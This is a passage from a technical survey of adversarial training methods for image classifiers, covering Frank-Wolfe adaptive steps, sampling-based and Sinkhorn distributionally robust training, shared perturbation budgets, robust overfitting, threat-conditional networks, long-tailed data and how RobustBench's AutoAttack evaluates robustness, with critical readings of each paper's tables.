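Under an ℓ∞ limit, this length falls as more gradient signs flip during the search. If αₗ is the weight of step l in the final change, and sₗⱼ is the share of signs that differ between steps l and j, their Theorem 1 is equivalent to

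(length / maximum length)² = 1 − 4 Σ αₗαⱼsₗⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of steps. For two equally weighted steps, this becomes 1 − s. If 10% of the signs flip between the steps, the length is 95% of the maximum. If 30% flip, it is 84%. PGD has no such relation, because large enough steps push every pixel to its limit whatever the gradient does in between.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at 8/255 for 30 passes through the data. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked around pass 15 and had begun to collapse by about pass 23. The length of the Frank-Wolfe attacks dropped at the same time, even for a two-step attack that fooled the network on only 16% of images. After the collapse, more than 30% of the signs flipped between the two steps, compared with as few as 10% in more robust networks. Training with ten Frank-Wolfe steps instead kept the attack length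 high throughout.

Frequent sign flips indicate that the loss bends sharply within the permitted range. Earlier work cited by Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that the loss in collapsed networks can be higher partway along the FGSM step than at its end. FGSM evaluates only the end point, so training never corrects the high loss in between, which multi-step attacks can find.

Most remedies for the collapse change the starting point, the step size or the shape of the loss. *SORA* describes methods that start FGSM from a random point, adjust the step for each image or penalise unusual adversarial examples. A random start doesn't always prevent the collapse. Penalising disagreement between gradients is more reliable but needs a second round of differentiation, which slows training. Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the network's weights that doesn't appear in the training loss.

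### Adapting the number of steps

If the signs rarely flip, extra attack steps add little. If two equally weighted steps produce a perturbation with 95% of the maximum length, the second step moves the perturbation by only about 31% of that maximum. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts prove similar bounds for more steps. They also show that when the signs rarely flip and the gradient of the loss is smooth, a few steps and many steps lead to similar parameter updates.

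Their training method, FW-Adapt, uses this to choose the number of steps K during training:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, train on a few batches with two Frank-Wolfe steps and record the average attack length.
2. If it exceeds a threshold r, expressed as a share of the maximum, halve the K of the previous pass, down to a minimum of one step.
3. Otherwise, add two steps, up to a set maximum.
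4. Use the new K for the rest of the pass.

The threshold therefore sets how much variation in the gradient signs the method tolerates before it searches harder. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks for 30 passes and tested them with 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. These are results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
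|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 82.3% | 50.1% | 45.4% | 49.8 min |
| PGD, 5 steps | 82.5% | 49.9% | 45.5% | 28.3 min |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.4% | 48.5% | 44.1% | 15.3 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 78.4% | 40.6% | 36.0% | 11.1 min |
| FGSM with a gradient penalty | 78.0% | 41.4% | 36.4% | 31.8 min |
| FGSM with an adapted step size | 84.0% | 43.8% | 39.7% | 13.9 min |
| FW-Adapt, r = 0.865 | 83.3% | 45.8% | 41.8% | 11.5 min |
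| FW-Adapt, r = 0.900 | 82.3% | 49.7% | 45.1% | 16.9 min |

FW-Adapt clearly improves on the one-step methods. At r = 0.865 it took about as long as FGSM with a random start and was nearly six points more accurate under AutoAttack. At r = 0.900 it came within half a point of ten-step PGD in about a third of the time.

Two-step PGD took slightly less time than FW-Adapt at r = 0.900 and was only one point less robust. On CIFAR-100, two-step PGD reached 22.0% accuracy under AutoAttack in 15.3 minutes, and FW-Adapt reached 21.6% in 15.1 minutes. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tried 15 thresholds for FW-Adapt but only five step counts for PGD, then reported the best trade-offs, which may favour FW-Adapt slightly.

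At 8/255, much of the benefit thus seems to come from taking a second step, and little from choosing Frank-Wolfe or adapting K. The adaptive rule can help more at 16/255, where the robustness gap between two-step and ten-step PGD is much larger. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report their largest improvements over fast methods at this limit.

A solver that uses less compute doesn't necessarily preserve clean accuracy either. FGSM with a random start did worse than ten-step PGD on both clean and attacked images. By contrast, "free" adversarial training, which reuses the gradients from parameter updates to build its attacks, kept 90.1% clean accuracy at its fastest setting. It reached only 23.0% under AutoAttack, so it gained clean accuracy by training against a weaker adversary.

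### Sampling instead of maximising

All the solvers so far look for one bad change to each image. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, instead draw changes at random from a distribution that favours high losses. They show that the worst-case training problem is equivalent to one over such distributions, and that under mild conditions the best density has the form

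density of δ ∝ max(0, L(θ, x + δ, y) − μ)

for a threshold μ that depends on the example. A high threshold concentrates the distribution on the worst changes.

Their training method, DALE, sets the threshold μ to zero because the right value is unknown. This weakens the adversary. For example, suppose an input can move by δ between −1 and 1, and its loss is 1 + δ. The worst loss is 2, but the average loss under a density proportional to the loss is only 4/3.

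In practice, the sampler is much closer to PGD than this example suggests. It repeats the update

δ ← Π( δ + η sign( ∇ log L + √(2ηT) ξ ) )

where Π is the projection, η the step size, T a temperature and ξ random noise. The logarithm doesn't change the gradient's signs, since the loss is positive. At T = 0, the update is therefore exactly signed PGD. At higher temperatures, the noise can reverse the sign where the gradient is weak but rarely where it is strong.

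DALE also changes the training loss. It adds the clean loss with a weight ν and adjusts ν after each pass. The weight rises when the average clean loss exceeds a target ρ and falls when it is below the target. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
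| DALE, target ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, target ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, target ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, fixed weight ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, fixed weight ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

Robey and colleagues conclude that DALE's robustness depends on adjusting the weight during training. The table only partly supports this. No fixed weight they tried reached 51.7% under attack, but a fixed weight of 0.1 beat the adaptive version with ρ = 0.5 on both measures. They did not try fixed weights below 0.1, which might have been more robust.

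The role of the sampler is even less clear. A direct test would be to set T to zero, which gives ordinary PGD, and keep everything else the same, including the clean-loss weights. Without this test, the gain over PGD could come from the clean loss, the noise or both. The main comparison also uses only FGSM and PGD attacks, so DALE's advantage might shrink against a more varied set of attacks.

### Sinkhorn robust training

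Noise has a larger role in Sinkhorn robust training, which smooths the Wasserstein adversary over data distributions. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, starts from a penalised problem like that of WRM, the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues. An entropy term spreads each example's worst case over a range of inputs. For an example x, the altered input z has the density

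density of z ∝ exp( (L(θ, z, y) − (λ/2)‖z − x‖²) / (λε) )

Here λ/2 corresponds to the penalty γ in WRM, and ε controls the smoothing rather than setting a limit on distance. As ε approaches zero, the density concentrates on the best penalised move, and the method becomes WRM.

In the earlier one-dimensional example with loss z + z²/2, WRM with γ = 1 moves the input by exactly 1. The Sinkhorn adversary with λ = 2 draws its moves from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 2ε.

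The sampler uses Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with added noise:

z ← z + τ( ∇L/λ − (z − x) ) + √(2τε) ζ

where τ is the step size and ζ is standard normal noise. Noise lets the search leave a local peak, so convergence no longer requires the penalised loss to have a single maximum. For smooth losses, it is enough that the loss varies within a limited range B.

That guarantee can be extremely weak. It depends on the factor exp(−4B/(λε)), and the required number of steps grows at least as fast as the inverse square of this factor. With B = 10, λ = 20 and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the formula gives more than 10¹⁷ steps. Raising ε to 1 increases the factor to 0.14. A larger ε adds more smoothing, which makes sampling easier to analyse but moves the adversary further from the worst case.

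Wang also gives a version that saves time by keeping an altered copy of each example between updates and moving it one noisy step at a time. The proof for this version assumes infinitely many copies per example. For both versions, the theorems bound the work by a quantity proportional to ϱ⁻⁶, where ϱ is the target size of the training gradient, so halving the target multiplies the bound by 64. The paper's introduction gives a better exponent of −4 for the second version, but the theorem gives −6.

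Wang compared the Sinkhorn method with WRM under ℓ2-limited PGD attacks, using the same small ELU architecture as Sinha and colleagues. On MNIST, the Sinkhorn method made fewer errors at every attack size. A smoothing of 0.1 was best against small attacks, and 1 was best against larger ones. On CIFAR-10, a smoothing of 0.01 already improved on WRM.

The method was very sensitive to ε. With ε = 1, clean accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. This was presumably on CIFAR-10, since the same value worked on MNIST. Wang explains that the altered training images no longer contained features the network could learn.

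This is expected from the density formula, which adds noise with variance ε to every pixel value even when the penalty is very large. The typical change is 0.1 at ε = 0.01, and at ε = 1 it is 1, the full range from black to white. Handwritten digits may remain partly recognisable to a network under noise that destroys a photograph, because their strokes cover many neighbouring pixels with nearly the same value.

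The same calculation raises doubts about how well Wang matched the two methods. The stated aim was to limit the ℓ2 distance between original and altered images to at most 4% of the average image norm, or about 0.37 on MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a smoothing of 0.1 should by itself move a digit by about 8.9, and no penalty can remove that noise. Either the sampler stopped far short of its target distribution, or the Sinkhorn adversary made changes much larger than the limit. Training on images with random noise of the same variance would show how much of the improvement requires an adversary.

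### When a stronger solver changes the model

During training, a stronger solver affects the network only if the weaker one was missing changes that matter.

In PGD training on CIFAR-10, going from five steps to ten barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy stayed at about 45%, while training took 1.8 times as long. At 16/255, accuracy was 16.5% with two steps, 22.3% with five and 22.6% with ten, so two steps were too few at this larger limit.

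To check whether the training solver missed any changes, a developer can attack the trained network with a stronger solver. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with projected Sinkhorn, this lowers accuracy from 81.0% to about 42%, so a better training solver would probably have helped. The same test is uninformative for an ordinarily trained network, because that network never trained against either solver. A small drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than a large one, since gradient masking can make both solvers fail on the same images.

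## Training experiments that change the budget or the set of distributions

Ordinary PGD training gives every image the same perturbation limit, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Researchers have tried letting some images exceed this limit, sharing one budget across the data set, giving difficult images more weight, and varying the limit between training steps or classes. Most of these methods still use a gradient search close to PGD, so comparing them with ordinary PGD training mainly tests the effect of changing the permitted set.

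### A soft limit with a moving price

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, constructed a shared-budget problem that includes PGD training and TRADES as special cases. WRM's framework can't express TRADES, because its loss depends only on the altered input, while the TRADES loss compares the model's outputs on the clean and altered inputs. Bui and colleagues therefore store each example as a triple (x, x, y), with two copies of the input. Turning it into (x′, x″, y′) costs the adversary

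c(x, x′) + ∞ × c(x, x″) + ∞ × 1{y ≠ y′}

where the last factor is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. Only the first copy can move at a finite cost, so the loss can use the altered input x′ and the original x together. The choice of loss then determines the method:

- UDR-PGD uses L(f(x), y) + β L(f(x′), y).
- UDR-TRADES uses L(f(x), y) + β KL(f(x′), f(x)), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

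Unified distributional robustness (UDR) has a shared budget that limits the average transport cost to ε. To recover the pointwise methods, Bui and colleagues assign infinite cost to every move longer than ε, and they prove in Theorem 1 that the UDR and pointwise problems are then equivalent. As with an order-∞ budget, the shared limit then has no effect, and the adversary can move each example to its own worst point within ε.

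An infinite cost gives a gradient method nothing to follow, so the practical version uses a softer one. A move of length r costs r up to the limit and ε + (r − ε)/τ beyond it. With ε = 8/255 and the recommended τ of 4/255, a move of 8/255 costs 0.031 and a move of 9/255 costs 0.281. One training update goes as follows:

1. Start each altered image at a random point within ε of the original.
2. Take ten steps. Each step moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction of its gradient's sign, then pulls the image back towards the original. The pull is proportional to a price λ, and there is no projection.
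3. Compare the batch's average cost with ε. Lower λ if the average is below ε, and raise it if the average is above.
4. Update the model's parameters on the clean and altered images.

UDR therefore fixes the budget and adjusts the price, while WRM fixes the price and lets the budget vary.

Bui and colleagues illustrate the effect with artificial two-dimensional data, in which points near the decision boundary moved further than ε and points far from it stayed close to where they started. Against an attack with twice the training limit, UDR-PGD reached 82.6% accuracy and PGD training reached 74.5%. However, the penalty for moving points fell to zero from every starting value, so by the end the number and size of the steps probably limited the adversary more than the penalty did.

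They then trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, and the much larger WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The table gives results at 8/255. The PGD attack took 200 steps on ResNet-18 and 100 on the larger network.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 86.4% | 46.0% | 42.5% |
| ResNet-18 | UDR-PGD | 86.4% | 48.9% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 80.8% | 51.9% | 49.1% |
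| ResNet-18 | UDR-TRADES | 84.4% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | 84.9% | 55.0% | 52.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | UDR-PGD | 84.6% | 55.7% | 53.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 85.7% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | UDR-TRADES | 84.9% | 57.4% | 54.5% |

On ResNet-18, the soft limit improved robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, and with TRADES it also raised clean accuracy by 3.6 points. But the AutoAttack figures for that network come from only 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On the larger network, tested on all 10,000 images, the gains under AutoAttack were below one point and clean accuracy fell slightly.

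UDR-PGD also trained on larger changes than PGD did. By the end of training, its largest pixel change averaged 0.034, compared with 0.031 for PGD, and 78% of its pixel changes exceeded the nominal limit. To test whether size explained the gain, Bui and colleagues retrained the PGD network with limits of 0.034 and 0.037. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 46.7% and 44.9% respectively, still below UDR-PGD's 48.9%. A slightly larger fixed limit therefore doesn't reproduce the gain, though this check used only PGD attacks. Bui and colleagues also tried WRM but could not get reasonable performance from it.

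### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

UDR's soft limit still keeps most changes close to 8/255. Bai and colleagues (2025) allow a wider spread by replacing the pointwise adversary in TRADES with a shared budget of order 2. They used this method to fine-tune networks that already resisted pointwise attacks, running up to 20 more epochs on 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

The five networks, all from RobustBench, differ in their original training data. The TRADES network and one by Chen and Lee used only CIFAR-10. Gowal, Qin and colleagues had added photographs from an external collection. Cui, Tian and colleagues and Wang, Pang and colleagues had each used 20 million synthetic images. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, under 20-step attacks with a budget of 8/255:

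| Network | Extra data in original training | Clean accuracy | Pointwise attack | Shared-budget attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Chen and Lee | None | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues | External photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| Cui and colleagues | 20 million synthetic images | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
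| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 20 million synthetic images | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Accuracy under the shared-budget attack rose for all five networks, while clean accuracy fell by about 1 to 3.6 points. Networks trained without extra data gained 8 to 10 points under the attack and also improved in pointwise accuracy. Those trained with synthetic data gained 4 to 5 points and lost 1 to 2 points of pointwise accuracy. This difference is likely because fine-tuning used only the original photographs, so the networks trained on more data lost some of what they had learned from the additional images. Bai and colleagues suggest training such networks from scratch on a loss that combines both adversaries, but left this for future work because of the computation it would take.

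The method was sensitive to its settings. For each network, Bai and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate, averaging rule and layers to train, then reported the best. On the TRADES network, training only the last layer lowered accuracy under both attacks. On the network by Cui and colleagues, training all layers with a learning rate of 0.1 cut clean accuracy to between 58% and 64%.

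These experiments include no control that fine-tunes the same networks with ordinary TRADES for 20 passes. Pointwise accuracy also rose on the networks without extra data, so some of their improvement may come from more training and choosing the best pass on held-out images. The added compute is modest compared with the original training, which ran for 100 to 2,400 passes. With batches of 512, the sensitivity estimate adds about 40% to the number of gradients that each update needs for the attack.

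The attack scores are probably too high as well. Bui and colleagues list an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.1% for the original TRADES network, four points below its pointwise score in the table. The shared-budget figures may be further off. On CIFAR-100, Le and colleagues attacked a network by Wang, Pang and colleagues with a shared budget of order 2. Its accuracy was 24.9% under W-PGD, the attack used for testing here, but only 14.1% under their strongest attack. Fine-tuning here also used W-PGD, so it could have produced some resistance specific to that attack.

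### Robust overfitting and a budget for sampling error

Choosing the best pass matters because accuracy on attacked test images often peaks partway through training and then declines. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this decline, known as robust overfitting, in 2020. It typically begins shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate and is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in one-step training. They found that standard remedies such as data augmentation worked no better than stopping early.

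Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that UDR suffers from it too. They attribute the problem to statistical error, the difference between a finite training set and the distribution it came from. Their method, statistically robust WDRO (SR-WDRO), adds a second budget γ for this error. A distribution D′ is permitted if some intermediate distribution D″ satisfies both

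W_p(Dₙ, D″) ≤ ε and KL(D″, D′) ≤ γ

where Dₙ is the training data. The adversary first moves the images within the Wasserstein ball and then changes how much each altered image counts. In practice, the program finds the altered images with UDR and chooses weights pᵢ for the n images in a batch. The weights sum to 1 and maximise Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ, subject to

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1/(n pᵢ)) ≤ γ

For example, suppose a batch contains two images with losses of 1 and 3. Equal weights give an average loss of 2. At the default γ of 0.1, the weights become 0.29 and 0.71, and the loss rises to 2.43. No image's weight can reach zero, because the logarithm would become infinite.

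Liu and colleagues prove that the training loss, computed with a slightly larger movement budget, is an upper bound on the loss on attacked test data. The bound fails with probability at most e^(−γn)(4/δ)^m, where n is the size of the training set and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible inputs. They argue that m is manageable because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 independent ways. But with 50,000 images, γ = 0.1 and an extra movement budget of 8/255, the guarantee requires m to be below about 900, and covering a 26-dimensional unit cube with ℓ∞ balls of the corresponding radius takes roughly 10³⁹ balls. The evidence for the method at this scale therefore comes from experiments.

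The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs of 200 passes. All networks were trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and attacked with ten-step PGD under the same limit. HR (holistic robust training) is an earlier method that applies a similar reweighting to pointwise adversarial training.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best pass | Robust accuracy, last pass | Decline (points) |
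|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% | 7.8 |
| ResNet-18 | UDR-PGD | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% | 6.6 |
| ResNet-18 | HR | 84.0% | 51.2% | 47.3% | 3.9 |
| ResNet-18 | SR-WDRO | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% | 3.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 86.5% | 55.6% | 48.8% | 6.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | UDR-PGD | 86.0% | 55.8% | 49.0% | 6.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | HR | 84.9% | 52.5% | 48.5% | 4.0 |
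| WideResNet-28-10 | SR-WDRO | 84.5% | 53.9% | 51.3% | 2.6 |

SR-WDRO keeps more of its robust accuracy late in training. Its final robust accuracy was 3.4 points higher than PGD's on ResNet-18 and 2.5 points higher on the wider network, but its clean accuracy was 1.5 and 2.0 points lower, respectively. Most of the reduction in overfitting on CIFAR-10 seems to come from the reweighting, since HR had nearly the same effect with pointwise limits. On CIFAR-100, HR barely helped, and SR-WDRO reduced the decline in robust accuracy only from 7.5 points to 5.9.

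At the best pass, however, PGD was more robust than SR-WDRO on both networks. A developer who saves the network at its peak therefore gains no robust accuracy from SR-WDRO at 8/255. The peak accuracies are slightly too high for every method, because Liu and colleagues used the test images to find the peaks. They also give only one clean accuracy per method, so the table can't show how much early stopping lowers clean accuracy.

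A larger γ reduces overfitting further but gives more weight to the hardest images. Raising γ from 0 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy from 84.8% to 80.4%.

### Several samples or a gradient penalty

Some methods, such as Sinkhorn robust training, use a spread of harmful changes to each image instead of the single worst one. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) keeps several altered copies of each image. Its best method, WFR-DRO, can move the copies and change their weights. A pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned with WFR-DRO for 20 epochs had a clean error of 11.1% on CIFAR-10. WFR-DRO made fewer errors than WRM and the other Sinkhorn-type methods at every non-zero attack strength, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD attacks. However, it used more compute than WRM, because every method took 20 inner steps but WFR-DRO took them for eight copies of each image.

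*DRO-Augment Framework* (Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis, 2025) reduces computation by skipping the inner search. It adds the first-order estimate of the worst-case rise in loss to the training objective, as a penalty on the size of the input gradients, and combines this with data augmentation, which is training on randomly altered or blended images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey clothing images, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 by about five points with each of three augmentation methods, but the best combination reached only 44.6%. On MNIST, the best was 80.9% at 8/255, while Bui and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 94.0% at 0.3, a limit almost ten times as large. The CIFAR experiments tested only common corruptions such as blur and noise, so the method's robustness to adversarial attacks on colour photographs remains untested there.

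### One model for many threat levels

A network trained against attacks of up to 8/255 loses accuracy on clean inputs. Training a separate network for each likely attack strength avoids this but multiplies the amount of training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) instead trains one network that takes the expected attack limit as a second input.

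Their Threat Conditional Network (TCN) converts the limit ε into a list of sine and cosine values. A small additional network turns these into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of the main network's intermediate features:

adjusted features = (1 + Γ(ε)) × features + B(ε)

During training, the program draws ε at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, runs PGD at that limit, and gives the network the same ε. The additions to ResNet-18 increase its parameters by 4.6% and its computation per image by about 0.1%.

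Hou and Liu compare TCN with networks trained at one fixed limit and with a network trained on random limits without the extra input. These are accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where "matching" means that the training limit, or the limit given to TCN, equals the attack's limit:

| Training | Attack | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 20-step PGD | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
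| PGD at random limits | 20-step PGD | 87.6% | 83.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% |
| Five PGD networks, matching | 20-step PGD | 95.1% | 86.8% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 43.1% |
| TCN, matching | 20-step PGD | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| TCN, always given 8/255 | 20-step PGD | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% |
| Five PGD networks, matching | AutoAttack | 95.1% | 83.7% | 75.0% | 56.1% | 31.3% |
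| TCN, matching | AutoAttack | 93.9% | 84.3% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 25.3% |

TCN does about as well as five specialised networks under PGD, but falls six points behind at 8/255 under AutoAttack. On WideResNet-28-10, the AutoAttack gap at 8/255 is 13 points, with 24.5% for TCN and 37.5% for PGD training. Hou and Liu write that TCN matches or beats the best fixed-limit network at every limit and under every attack, but their AutoAttack results contradict this at the larger limits. On the wider network, TCN's accuracy drops 22 points when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 8 points for the PGD-trained network. This suggests that gradient masking accounts for part of TCN's apparent robustness.

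The baseline is also weak. Hou and Liu's PGD-trained ResNet-18 has 31.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Liu and colleagues got 41.6% with the same architecture and the same number of passes. Hou and Liu used one twenty-fifth as much weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which may explain some of the difference.

TCN's high clean accuracy depends on the operator knowing that there is no attack. If the operator sets the input to 0 and an attacker uses 8/255, accuracy under PGD falls to 11.7%. An operator who can't tell whether there is an attack would have to choose 8/255, which lowers clean accuracy to 87.4%. That is still 3.4 points better than PGD training at 8/255, but the AutoAttack deficit remains.

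Hou and Liu also varied how often training used clean images. The shares below follow from their sampling formula, and the robust accuracies are for PGD at 8/255:

| Share of clean draws | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.1% | 43.5% | 94.2% | 48.3% |
| 33% | 92.8% | 44.9% | 94.6% | 46.6% |
| 43% | 93.9% | 45.2% | 94.4% | 45.4% |
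| 50% | 93.6% | 44.2% | 94.9% | 43.7% |

On the wider network, increasing the share from 20% to 50% raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points. ResNet-18 did not lose robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same increase raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 64.5% to 68.7%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 18%.

The results on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, were worse. TCN on WideResNet-28-10 reached 21.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that limit.

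### Different limits for common and rare classes

CIFAR-10 has equally many images of every class, but real data often have a few common classes and many rare ones. A network trained on such long-tailed data tends to favour the common classes. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, counter this by giving rare classes a larger limit during training, which pushes the decision boundary away from them. Their method, RobustLT, sets the limit for class y to

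ε_y = (1 − α)ε + αε × √(log K_y) / (average of √(log K) over the training data)

where K_y is the number of images in the most common class divided by the number in class y, and α controls how unequal the limits are. Suppose 90% of the images belong to one class and 10% to another, with α = 0.1 and ε = 8/255. The common class gets a limit of 7.2/255 and the rare class 15.2/255. The average over the training images is still 8/255.

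Zhang and colleagues present this average as a bound on the order-∞ Wasserstein distance, but that distance depends on the longest move, which in the example can reach 15.2/255. The rule instead fixes an order-1 budget. It distributes this budget according to class frequency, whereas the shared budgets of Staib and Jegelka are distributed according to the gradient. RobustLT also raises all limits gradually from zero early in training, to keep the altered data from changing too abruptly between updates.

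The main experiments use WideResNet-28-10 and 20-step PGD at 8/255. On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, where the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest, RobustLT raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 58.3% to 61.6%. On the long-tailed CIFAR-100, which has a ratio of 10, it raised robust accuracy on the rarest 80% of classes from 13.3% to 16.3%, compared with 15.0% for UDR. Zhang and colleagues also report gains under AutoAttack, and smaller gains on ResNet-18.

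Changing the loss helped more on CIFAR-10. AT-BSL, an existing method that adjusts the loss for class frequencies and adds data augmentation, reached 77.1% clean accuracy, and adding RobustLT raised this to 77.6%. On CIFAR-100, however, adding RobustLT raised AT-BSL's robust accuracy on the rare classes from 18.8% to 23.3%, so the unequal limits improve robustness beyond what the adjusted loss achieves. Because the rare classes train at limits above 8/255, a network trained with ordinary PGD at a larger uniform limit would be a useful control.

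### Gains at equal clean accuracy and compute

A method that improves robust accuracy while losing clean accuracy may only have moved along the usual trade-off. A developer can make the same exchange by training PGD at a larger limit. Liu and colleagues trained their methods at several limits, which makes it possible to check. The table gives the final ResNet-18 networks, all trained on the same CIFAR-10 images and attacked at 8/255:

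| Training | Training limit | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 84.8% | 41.6% |
| PGD | 10/255 | 82.3% | 43.2% |
| PGD | 12/255 | 79.6% | 44.5% |
| UDR-PGD | 8/255 | 83.9% | 42.8% |
| SR-WDRO | 8/255 | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| SR-WDRO | 10/255 | 80.6% | 45.9% |

SR-WDRO at 8/255 beats PGD at 10/255 on both measures. At equal clean accuracy, UDR-PGD is about 0.6 points more robust than PGD, and SR-WDRO is about 1.5 points more robust, as estimated by linear interpolation between the first two PGD results.

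Differences in compute probably don't explain these gains. On the same graphics card, training for 200 passes took 3.5 hours with PGD and 3.9 with either UDR-PGD or SR-WDRO. The extra 12 or 13% of time would allow another attack step or two with PGD, but even going from five steps to ten hardly changed accuracy at 8/255 in Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's experiments.

The comparison covers only networks trained to the end, when robust overfitting has already hurt PGD most. At the best epoch, SR-WDRO's advantage at 8/255 disappears, and UDR-PGD leads PGD by 0.3 points on ResNet-18 and 0.2 on WideResNet-28-10, about as much as results vary between training runs.

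## Public benchmarks and what their scores measure

Most training experiments compare a few methods, and each research group chooses its own attacks and settings. Public benchmarks test many more networks in the same way. RobustBench ranks finished networks whose developers choose the data, architecture and training method. PRBench trains its own networks, so it can compare training methods more directly.

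### How RobustBench tests a network

RobustBench tests every network on a given list against the same set of permitted input changes, within a fixed pointwise budget. The limits are the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Separate lists measure accuracy on common corruptions, which involve no attacker.

Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero. A network that rounds its inputs, for example, gives a gradient attack no direction to follow.
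- The output is deterministic. Random components make gradients noisy, and the same image can get different labels on different runs.
- The network doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or expensive.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, but the rules could also exclude a robust design. Croce and colleagues accept this possible bias and say they will lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests become available.

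The standard test is AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to change into adversarial examples:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size (APGD) maximises the cross-entropy.
2. The same search maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss based on the gaps between the network's scores.
3. The FAB attack looks for the smallest change that leads to a chosen wrong label.
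4. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs and needs no gradients.

For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss is −(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃), where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in descending order. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give a loss of −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the predicted labels and the DLR loss unchanged, but the cross-entropy falls from 0.14 to about 10⁻⁸⁷. That rounds to zero in single precision, so the first attack has no gradient to follow.

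Running several attacks can lower the measured accuracy. On one ResNet-18 from RobustBench, Le and colleagues measured an accuracy of 58.4% under APGD with cross-entropy, 57.6% under APGD with DLR and 55.5% under all of AutoAttack. The full suite took about 20 times as long as either APGD attack. On Pan's networks, however, the last two attacks in the suite didn't lower accuracy any further than the APGD attacks had.

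AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so the software flags suspicious results, such as a gradient-free attack that does better than the gradient attacks. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, lowered the measured accuracy of a network with an unusual activation function by more than ten points, to 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues then ran the attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

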